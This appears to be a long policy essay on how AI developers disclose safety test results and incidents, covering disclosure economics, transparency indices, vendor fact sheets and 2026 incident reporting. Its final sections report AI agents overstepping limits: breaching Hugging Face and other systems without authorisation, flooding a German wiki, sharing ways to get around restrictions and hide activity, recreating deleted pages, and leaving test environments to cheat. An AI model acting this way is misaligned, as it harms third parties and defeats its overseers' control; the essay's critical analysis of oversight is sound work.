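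Grossman's solution for products that are hard to assess is a warranty. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car was built, but they can see when it breaks down, and they have reason to distrust a seller who won't cover the repairs in full. The housing vendor could promise to compensate every tenant who misses an appeal deadline because the chatbot gave a wrong answer. However, in Grossman's model the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. A chatbot's mistakes also depend on what people ask it, and a tenant may never find out that the chatbot caused her to miss her deadline.

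### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in an experiment. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do and receivers what they believed.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting about what senders had left out, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

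It takes surprisingly few trusting readers to protect a bad developer. Return to the example in which every developer has tested and publishing is free, but suppose that a share *s* of buyers treat silence as no news at all and credit a silent developer with 50. The others correctly work out that the silent average T/2. If developers care about the average opinion of all buyers, the threshold is where

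50*s* + (1 − *s*) × T/2 = T, so T = 100*s* / (1 + *s*)

If a quarter of buyers are trusting, all developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and if half are, that threshold rises to 33. Sceptical buyers interpret this silence correctly, but on their own they can't give these developers enough reason to disclose.

Lack of feedback is a particular concern for AI. Someone who keeps buying fruit in unlabelled boxes soon learns what they tend to contain. Readers of system cards, by contrast, seldom find out what a missing test would have shown, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious they should be when a result is left out.

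### A test designed to be passed

A developer can also influence readers without hiding any result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who must report a test's outcome honestly but gets to design the test. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigations to carry out and must tell the judge everything they find. The numbers in that example also apply to a chatbot.

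Suppose a city thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot is safe, and will approve it if the chance is at least 50%. The developer wants approval whether or not the chatbot is safe. Without a test, the city rejects the chatbot. With a perfect test, the city approves it 30% of the time. The developer can raise that to 60% by designing a less accurate test that passes every safe chatbot and some unsafe ones.

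Imagine 100 chatbots like this, 30 safe and 70 unsafe. The city will trust a pass as long as at least half of the chatbots that pass are safe. The developer should therefore make sure that all 30 safe ones pass, and it can let 30 unsafe ones through with them. That is 3/7 of the unsafe ones:

Chance of passing = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Chance that a chatbot that passes is safe = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The city approves the chatbot 60% of the time, even though it knows both that only 30% of such chatbots are safe and why the developer chose this test.

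A test with these properties need not look suspicious. Perhaps 40 of the unsafe chatbots give dangerous answers to direct questions, and the other 30 do so only after a long conversation. A test that used only direct questions would fail the 40 and pass all the other chatbots. The developer could truthfully defend the test as cheap and easy to repeat.

The city gets no benefit from this test. If it had rejected all 100 chatbots, it would have judged 70 correctly. With the test, it also judges 70 correctly, approving the 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 of the unsafe ones. But its mistakes now put unsafe chatbots into use, whereas rejecting every chatbot would have denied tenants the safe ones.

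A stricter city would get a better test, because the developer could no longer afford to let so many unsafe chatbots through.

| Certainty that the city requires | Approved, out of 100 | Unsafe chatbots among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver can see how the sender designed the test and that the sender can't conceal the result. A city that didn't realise the test contained only direct questions might take a pass as near proof of safety, and then the developer could persuade it with an even weaker test. They also assume that the sender starts out knowing no more than the receiver. A developer has usually worked with its model for months and may have a good idea which tests it would fail.

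Requiring the developer to publish every result would not help in this case, because the developer already does so. The city would have to choose the test itself, or at least reject an easy one.

### The developer as the public's agent

A developer chooses what to test and publish partly on behalf of people whose interests differ from its own, which economists call a principal-agent problem. For example, a homeowner (the principal) can't see inside the walls, so the builder they hire (the agent) may save money by doing worse work there.

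Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply this idea to systems that make or inform decisions about people, including systems built on language models. One example is software that screens job applicants. They treat the public as the principal, and developers and deployers as its agents. Even without bad intentions, a company may put too little effort into making a system accurate, because outsiders can't tell how much better it could have done. It may also concentrate on the errors that people are most likely to notice. When it decides what to disclose, the company bears the costs, such as lawsuits and lost business, while most of the benefits go to other people.

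Cofone and Strandburg conclude that nobody should accept a company's appeal to trade secrecy at face value, though they agree that some are justified. They propose that companies routinely publish how often their systems make each kind of error, and for which groups of people. This would reveal little to competitors. If the errors were strongly lopsided, the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern.

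This approach suits a system that approves or rejects loans better than it suits a general chatbot. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that error rates are easiest to calculate for systems that make predictions, and that other systems need substitute measures. It is also debatable whether a private company is the public's agent. Cofone and Strandburg argue that laws on discrimination and consumer protection already give companies public duties in areas such as housing and credit. Their argument works well for the vendor of the housing chatbot, but less well for a developer whose general-purpose model falls under few such laws.

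The freedom to stay silent can also affect which systems developers build. Suppose buyers credit silent developers with a score of 41, as they do when half of developers have tested. A developer can build one chatbot that will certainly score 50, or another that is equally likely to score 90 or 0. The second is worse on average, at 45. But the developer can publish a 90 and hide a 0, so buyers will credit the second chatbot with about 66 on average. This gives the developer a reason to build the riskier and worse product. If buyers anticipate this, they will give silent developers less credit, and the developer may end up worse off than if it had no choice about what to publish.

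### What outsiders know about developers' tests

AI disclosure comes closest to the conditions for unravelling when a test is well known. OpenAI and xAI have reported results on the same virology test, so a reader who finds no virology score in another developer's card can reasonably ask why. Sometimes outsiders can run the test themselves, as SecureBio did with o3. OpenAI also named the tests it had dropped from the Astra card, so readers knew what was missing.

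Outsiders usually have no list of developers' private tests to compare with the published results. Singh and colleagues, for example, had to search for Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena.

The Future of Life Institute found no reported tests of biological or chemical risk for DeepSeek R1. Readers can't tell whether DeepSeek ran no such tests or ran some and withheld the results, which is the doubt in Dye's model. They should think somewhat worse of R1's safety because of the silence, but they can't conclude that it would have had the worst possible results.

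How much an omission should lower readers' opinion of a model depends on the developer. If a large company has published a certain test for each of its last five models and leaves it out for the sixth, it very probably ran the test again, and the omission is a strong warning. The same omission by a start-up without safety staff is much weaker evidence, because the start-up may never have run the test. Publishing a test once also makes a later omission look worse, so a new developer has some reason never to start. Smith mentions a model by Einhorn and Ziv (2008) in which companies' disclosure habits persist from one period to the next for a related reason. A law requiring every developer to run a particular test would remove the doubt about whether a result exists, since no developer could then plausibly claim to have none.

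The other premises hold only in part. Once a developer has a score, publishing it takes almost no effort, but publishing the details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can repeat a public test on a released model, but not one that used private questions or a helpful-only version. As for scepticism, the participants in Jin and colleagues' experiment only had to interpret one simple omission, whereas a reader of a 200-page system card first has to notice that something is missing.

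### Safety is not a single score

All the worked examples so far score chatbots on one scale and assume that everyone prefers a higher score. Grossman assumes that all buyers are identical and ranks products by what they would pay. These assumptions are reasonable for apples, but people disagree about what makes an AI system better.

A high score on a virology test may attract a vaccine laboratory and alarm a regulator. A developer that doesn't publish its score may be hiding a low score from the laboratory or a high one from the regulator. A reader who assumes the worst still doesn't know whether the score was low or high. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which an outside party may act against a company if the company's news is too good. In some outcomes of that model, the company publishes only moderate results. For virology, that would mean developers withhold the scores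 of both the weakest and the most dangerous AI models.

Readers can disagree even when they all care about safety. A model that refuses more medical questions is safer to someone worried about poisoners, but possibly less safe for a patient who needs to know whether two drugs interact.

The disclosure models also fail to explain why developers publish bad news. In the basic versions, no company reveals a result worse than readers would have assumed from its silence. Yet Anthropic volunteered that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. Smith notes a similar puzzle in financial markets, where managers forecast bad news more often than the disclosure models can account for. A company may gain more in the long run from a reputation for candour than from one flattering report, and it may later face a lawsuit if it hides bad news. AI developers might have a further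 motive, because customers who read that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable. Whatever the reason, one admission of a bad result is not good evidence that a developer has published all its bad results.

Finally, buyers in these models punish silence by paying less, but the people most affected by an AI system often don't pay for it. A tenant may correctly suspect that the housing vendor is hiding a bad result on eviction deadlines, but she can't negotiate the price or choose another chatbot. The vendor loses nothing unless the city shares her suspicion and is willing to cancel the contract.

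## Why published documents can pass for oversight

Suppose a city buys a chatbot to answer tenants' housing questions, and a tenant suspects the vendor of hiding a bad result. She needs city officials to share her suspicion, but they may be less inclined to if the vendor has sent them a 60-page safety report. They might assume that researchers have gone through the report, while the researchers assume that the city checked its claims before buying the chatbot. Only the vendor can see the transcripts, so nobody else knows how often the chatbot gets eviction deadlines wrong.

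Apparent oversight is a state in which published material leads people to believe that somebody is checking a system when no outsider can check it. If a vendor whose system affects tenants published nothing about it, the tenants would be no better protected, but fewer people would believe they were protected. The vendor can create this belief without selecting favorable findings. Readers could overestimate how much of its report anyone had verified even if the report was accurate and frank about bad results.

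The argument that apparent oversight does harm has four premises:

- Companies publish a great deal about their AI systems.
- People take publication as a sign that somebody is checking.
- Outsiders can't check the claims that matter most.
- People who believe that somebody is checking demand less oversight.

If all four claims are true, a company can weaken the pressure for real oversight by publishing more. Researchers can test the claims about publication and checking by reading the documents. It is harder to find out what people believe about those documents and whether those beliefs change what they demand.

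### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that make these models on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used in the final training run, and each satisfactory answer earns one point.

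| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers' own search | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an exact average of 40.69 for 2025, which its abstract rounds down to 40. This edition came out in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in October 2026.

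Much of the one-year fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes to the index itself rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The researchers added 55 new indicators, altered 36 and left only nine unchanged. They deliberately made some indicators stricter because companies had been earning points for uninformative statements, such as that a language model can generate text.

The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop of 6 points rather than 17. That drop partly reflects the harder indicators. It may also reflect who wrote the reports, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but left them to the researchers in 2025. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as the others in 2025, partly because companies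 used them to release new information.

Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

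The averages hide big differences between companies. Meta fell from 60 to 31, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's score depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, since there is little industry-wide pressure to be more or less transparent.

For apparent oversight, the topics matter more than the totals.

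| Topic | Share of indicators satisfied, on average |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for people who build on or use the model | 75% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Effects on users and the economy | 29% |
| Computing power | 26% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |

All 13 companies published their terms of use, but none gave detailed usage figures for its main model. A reader can therefore learn what a company forbids, but usually not how customers use its models. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

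Some companies publish a great deal on some topics. Anthropic and OpenAI produce system cards of a hundred pages or more, yet they scored 46 and 35 on the index. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose five members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. A company in that position would publish only enough to look responsible.

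The index, like STREAM, grades only the reporting, though people could also mistake a high score for oversight. IBM earned a point for its estimate that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues say outsiders would find such costs very difficult to estimate.

### Safety information about AI agents

AI agents can fill in web forms or edit files with little human involvement. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers up to the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, testing and social impact, and for these the researchers found no public information in 135 of 240 cases (56%). The missing share was highest for products that automate office work (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

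| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No public information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| A reference to a safety framework | 15 |
| Published scores for capability | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

Fifteen agents have a published safety framework, but at most five have published safety results, so at least ten have a framework and no published evidence of how safe they are. Staufer and colleagues see this uneven reporting as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies describe their principles in general terms and choose how much evidence to release.

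Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. HubSpot discloses that an outside firm, PacketLabs, tested Breeze's security by trying to break in, but it doesn't publish the method or the results. Customers who learn of the test may feel reassured, even though they can't tell what PacketLabs looked for or whether it found anything.

A document about a model can also mislead customers about an agent built on it. Most of the 30 agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A buyer who reads that model's system card might assume it covers the agent too, although the model's developer may never have tested the two together.

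Companies may have run tests even where their entries are blank. Staufer and colleagues worked from documents and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but developers made substantive comments on only four of the 30. Some vendors may show business customers test results that they don't publish, but the public can't check those results.

Outsiders can check some things without documents, because anyone with an account can test a public product. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack Perplexity's Comet browser, including hiding instructions in a web page that the agent would follow as if they came from its user. Staufer and colleagues had found no safety evaluation of Comet from Perplexity itself. The premise that outsiders can't check is therefore too strong if it means every claim about a product, but it is much better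 supported for claims about private test results or how often a system fails in ordinary use.

### The vendor fact sheet study

Public agencies often buy AI systems from companies much smaller than OpenAI, and they need to know whether a system suits their residents. To help them, the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, mostly American cities, counties and states, wrote a fact sheet for vendors to fill in. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry. Its staff review the sheets mainly for completeness and leave each agency to judge the accuracy and quality of the answers.

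*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed sheets and draws on interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers with AI expertise scored the sheets on a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group.

Vendors scored best on describing what a product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and only seven the highest. Some wrote that they had collected their data "with proprietary methods", or that they had trained the system on "tens of thousands of images", without explaining what the images showed.

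Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without explaining the test behind it. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available set of test questions, so buyers couldn't compare products.

A housing office can learn very little from a chatbot's accuracy score, even when the score is correct. Suppose a vendor tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions, 50 of them about eviction deadlines. If the chatbot gets all 50 of those wrong and another 50 wrong elsewhere, its accuracy is 90%. It would have the same accuracy if it got every eviction question right and made all 100 mistakes on questions about opening hours.

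The interviews help explain why the sheets turned out this way. Agency staff wanted them for due diligence before buying a system. They asked where the training data came from, what risks the system posed to women and people of colour, and whether the vendor would keep training it on the city's records. Vendors often saw the sheets as advertisements, because the registry might be the first place a customer came across their product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Under performance, several vendors reported how much staff time their product would save.

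Buyers and sellers were only partly divided. One public official reported not caring how a product worked as long as it solved the problem. Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help them stand out from weaker rivals.

Vendors also had practical reasons for being vague. They expected that anything they wrote to a public agency could reach a competitor through a public records request. Many had built their products on a model such as GPT-4, whose developer had never told them what data it was trained on, so even a more honest vendor could not have described that data.

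Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that documents like these can appear to disclose information without giving buyers a way to verify it. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the fact sheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trials and a way for agencies to share their experiences with vendors.

They also found that the sheets helped start conversations. A vendor that wrote that a "mandatory human review process" dealt with bias hadn't shown that the process worked, but the agency could then ask who the reviewers were, what they looked at, and how often they overruled the system. One agency employee described a vendor that gave an imperfect but sincere answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. Several vendors believed openness would bring them more government work in the long run.

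This small study covers vendors who dealt with one coalition, and the researchers were volunteers in that coalition at the time. It gives good evidence that the fact sheets lacked information buyers needed, but it doesn't show that any agency bought a bad product because a fact sheet reassured it.

### Whether readers mistake publication for checking

Judging from the interviews, buyers may look for signs that a product has been checked. When the sheets gave too little information, agencies often relied on certificates such as SOC 2, for which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. That audit does not test whether a chatbot gives tenants the right deadline, so an official who treated the certificate as evidence of general quality would be relying on a check that nobody had made.

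Privacy policies are a better-known example. The Pew Research Center reported in *Half of Online Americans Don't Know What a Privacy Policy Is* (2014) that 52% of internet users wrongly believed that a company with a posted privacy policy keeps all the information it collects about them confidential. The policy may instead say that the company sells the information. These users inferred that they were protected because a document existed, and apparent oversight depends on a very similar mistake.

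In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a prototype app that recommended meals. One group got no explanation for the recommendations, another got a real one, and a third got one that contained no information. People given the empty explanation trusted the app about as much as those given the real one. With about ten people in each group, the result is only suggestive.

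More disclosure doesn't always increase trust. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) describes an experiment in an online course where software adjusted the grades students gave one another. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless the course explained how it had calculated the grade. But when the course also gave them the detailed figures behind the calculation, the explanation no longer helped. A 200-page system card may similarly make some readers more suspicious.

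None of these studies involved a system card, so they support the premise by analogy. The mistake seems most likely among people who know that a company has published a safety report but haven't read it. Bloggers and researchers who do read the cards often object to them, as the disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's results showed. But a popular chatbot has far more customers than the few hundred people who read system cards closely, so the premise could be true of the public even if it is false of almost everyone who writes about the cards.

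### Whether people then demand less oversight

The best evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz report experiments in which modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

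If people respond in the same way to AI, safety frameworks from all the leading developers could weaken support for regulation even if each framework required little. But the companies in those experiments had promised to change their behaviour, while a system card mostly describes tests that a company has already run. People might also be right to want less regulation of a company that has improved. The drop in support counts as harm from apparent oversight only if it comes from a mistaken belief that somebody is checking.

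Recent events don't settle whether publishing documents reduces public demand for oversight. OpenAI publishes long system cards and updates them often, and California still sued it in November 2026. Publication didn't prevent the lawsuit, but nobody knows whether California would have sued sooner if OpenAI had published less. Publication can also increase demand for oversight when the news is bad. A reader who learns from a system card that a model escaped its sandbox might want a regulator for the first time.

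This premise is the least supported of the four, but a fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers could describe the housing chatbot to three random groups of voters and ask each whether the city should pay for an independent audit. The first group would hear nothing more. The second would also hear that the vendor had published a long safety report, and the third would hear about the report and learn that no outsider could verify it. The argument would be much stronger if support for an audit were lower in the second group than in the other two.

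Apparent oversight can do harm regardless of what voters think about audits. For example, a housing office that wrongly believes its chatbot has passed an outside check may offer it to tenants a year too early.

### Seeing a problem and being able to act on it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that a document may not be enough for oversight even if readers understand it perfectly and can check everything in it. They wrote that people who call for transparency tend to assume that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it and then be able to hold it accountable. They describe ten ways this can go wrong.

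The most important problem for public oversight is that information may reach people who have no power to use it. Publishing an embarrassing fact changes a company's behaviour only if the embarrassment could harm the company. After repeated disclosures that lead to nothing, people may even conclude that complaining is pointless.

Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it on their own. They would rather hold the whole system of people and software accountable than look inside one of its parts. For the housing chatbot, that would mean examining the model, the vendor's instructions to it, the city's contract and the staff who handle complaints.

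The same fact sheet can be very useful to one reader and of little use to another. A procurement officer who reads that a chatbot has "high accuracy" can ask for the test results and refuse to sign until they arrive. A tenant who reads the same words a year later can also ask, but the vendor doesn't have to answer her. The useful conversations that Kuehnert and colleagues describe were between vendors and agencies that might buy from them, so the vendors had good reason to keep talking.

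These limits of transparency are no reason to prefer secrecy. The officer could ask about the accuracy figure only because the vendor had claimed one.

### What critics have done with published documents

Defenders of system cards and safety frameworks can point out that much of the criticism of AI companies relies on these documents. Without the cards, outsiders would have found it much harder to compare developers' tests for biological risk, notice xAI's mistakes about its own scores, or show that a new document leaves out information that an older one contained.

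Wan and colleagues give an example of such an omission. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained that human reviewers and automated filters look for violations of its usage rules, and that users who keep breaking them may be warned, suspended or banned. Its card for o3 gave much less detail, mentioning, for instance, that the model can refuse to make an image if the request may violate OpenAI's policies. Because the earlier card was public, readers could see that OpenAI had disclosed less about enforcement, though it may have enforced its rules just as strictly as before.

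The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that compared developers' dangerous-capability tests, also grades AI companies on safety twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public data and information from the companies themselves, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

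WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". The four had earlier set red lines, levels of risk at which they would stop developing a model. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, reported that they had since weakened or abandoned them. The reviewers could make this accusation because the companies had published their commitments. If the red lines had existed only in internal memos, the companies could have changed them without anyone outside noticing.

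The grades also show that comparing companies can put pressure on those that publish little. Mistral came last and hadn't answered the institute's survey, though the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had tried many times to reach the company. When a journalist asked about the result, Mistral replied that the institute's method didn't suit a company that lets people download and modify its models. That is a reasonable point to debate, and Mistral might never have made it publicly without the ranking.

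Some comparisons have led companies to publish more. Companies that wrote reports for the 2024 transparency index released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft. In 2025, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and some of them did so for the first time because of the index.

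This is strong evidence that published documents do more than pacify people. A small number of determined readers can use them to find omissions and broken promises, and sometimes to extract more information. It is weaker evidence that the documents produce oversight, because none of these readers could make a company restore a red line. Tegmark himself concluded that voluntary safety promises aren't enough.

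Published documents can reach people with more power, though it takes time. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the 2023 transparency index for the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act and for a bill introduced in the US Congress. They are describing their own project's influence, and they acknowledge that the Act requires fairly little public disclosure. But if their account is right, a table of what companies had failed to disclose helped persuade legislators that disclosure should no longer be entirely voluntary. That is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about apparent oversight.

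## Which incidents become public, and when

Critics can find omissions in a system card by comparing it with earlier ones, but they have no document to criticise when a company says nothing about an accident.

Every company that runs AI systems has a disclosure threshold, a written or unwritten rule for deciding which events to announce. A low threshold might cover every time a model did something its developer didn't intend, while a high one might cover only events that harmed someone outside the company. A company that publishes more incident reports than its rivals may therefore have more accidents, or just a lower threshold.

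The threshold also has to account for near misses, events that could have done harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how to report near misses and which reports should be mandatory.

Delay is harder to judge than silence because four dates are easy to confuse: when the event happened, when the company learned of it, when the people affected were told, and when the public found out. Suppose on 1 March the housing chatbot starts telling tenants they have 60 days to appeal when they have only 30. An engineer notices on 10 April. The vendor corrects the chatbot and writes to the tenants on 20 May, and a newspaper runs the story on 15 July.

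A tenant who got her notice on 5 March had to appeal by 4 April, before anyone at the vendor knew about the mistake, so only better monitoring could have helped her. Another tenant got his notice on 15 April and had until 15 May to appeal. By that deadline the vendor had known for five weeks, and a prompt letter would have saved his appeal. The newspaper report came too late for both of them, but it could still help tenants in another city that uses the same chatbot.

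### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers acknowledged that their models had reached external systems without permission, often during tests of hacking ability. Where the table leaves a date blank, the date may still have been published.

| Case | Happened | Company knew | Those affected told | Public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it itself | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
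| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May–22 June | Probably by 21 June | | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | | | | By 16 September | Third parties |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | | | | By 27 September | |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | After the Hugging Face breach | | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Tests run with the security firm Irregular (Meta and Google) | | | | By 10 August (Meta) | Meta |

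In at least three of the four OpenAI cases, someone outside the company disclosed the event first. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it.

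The date when a company "knew" depends on who has to know and what they have to know. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and made its role public the next day. But by its own account, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't allowed as early as late May, about six weeks before the attack. Axios ran this as its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The breach had not yet happened when the team saw those signals, but the team already knew about behaviour that the company might have investigated or announced.

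Anthropic's delay was different because the company seems to have been unaware of its incidents for most of that time. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and the review found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest activity to April and the announcement to 30 July. The Indian Express counts Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents "months after the fact". That is true of Anthropic, but it published nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

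The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Meta and British government researchers among those whose disclosures showed models leaving their test environments to cheat.

### The German wiki

Between late May and late June 2026, AI agents made roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

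OpenAI announced none of this. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and other researchers working with a group called the Nightingale Collective found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's public edit history. The dates below come from their reconstruction, as SiliconANGLE, Willison and Reuters reported it.

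- *11 May.* Agents post test links on the practice page of another wiki.
- *24 May.* Agents make their first successful edits to DSEwiki.
- *June.* The moderator notices and starts deleting pages. The agents create backups.
- *19 June.* One agent tells the others where to look if a page disappears.
- *21 June.* Visitors using addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network start to browse the site the way people do.
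- *22 June.* The editing stops.

The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up online. They used the wiki to share answers, sources, and ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

The researchers also had to work out whose agents these were. About half had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact is conclusive, since an agent can call itself anything and Azure has many customers. The visits from OpenAI's own network the day before the editing stopped are much stronger evidence. OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September, the day after the researchers published their report.

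Reuters had the report in advance and added an account of what OpenAI already knew. In Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication.

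Anonymous sources allege the resistance, and the other side disputes their account. There is better evidence that OpenAI knew about the episode, because the company later acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed it and explained why. The network addresses suggest that someone at OpenAI was looking at the wiki 75 days before the public heard of it. That person may not have been one of the officials Reuters describes, who could have learned about it much later.

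Once the report was out, other people could look for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who began searching within hours of the first story and kept finding new ones. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found several more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages or shared data without permission. The Nightingale researchers had published their data, and Willison turned it into a database that anyone can search.

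### Was it too minor to report?

OpenAI said it didn't disclose the wiki activity because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. It explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be covered in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face breach went through OpenAI's ordinary procedure for security incidents, which is why the public heard about it so quickly.

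The first reason has some merit. Anyone may edit DSEwiki, so the agents didn't need to break in to post there. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real and finds that the episode doesn't fit neatly into the reporting categories of the EU code that OpenAI has signed. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have made up the distinction after being caught, since it had already handled the two incidents differently.

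However, the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the website. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed, and *Incident 1668* in the AI Incident Database records the dispute. Even if the activity was not a breach, OpenAI's agents overran somebody else's website and made new pages when the moderator tried to remove the old ones, so the moderator had good reason to want to know who was responsible.

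On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI didn't consider any of this a breach, according to Mother Jones. But Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, cited the disclosure as evidence of "dozens" of cases in which agents had accessed information without authorisation (News, *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). If a company announces only breaches, what the public learns depends on how the company defines a breach.

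The second reason is weaker. OpenAI had previously described misbehaviour by its internal coding agents and by GPT-5.6. Readers of those documents would have known that its models sometimes evade restrictions, but not that agents were coordinating in public, on such a scale, on someone else's site.

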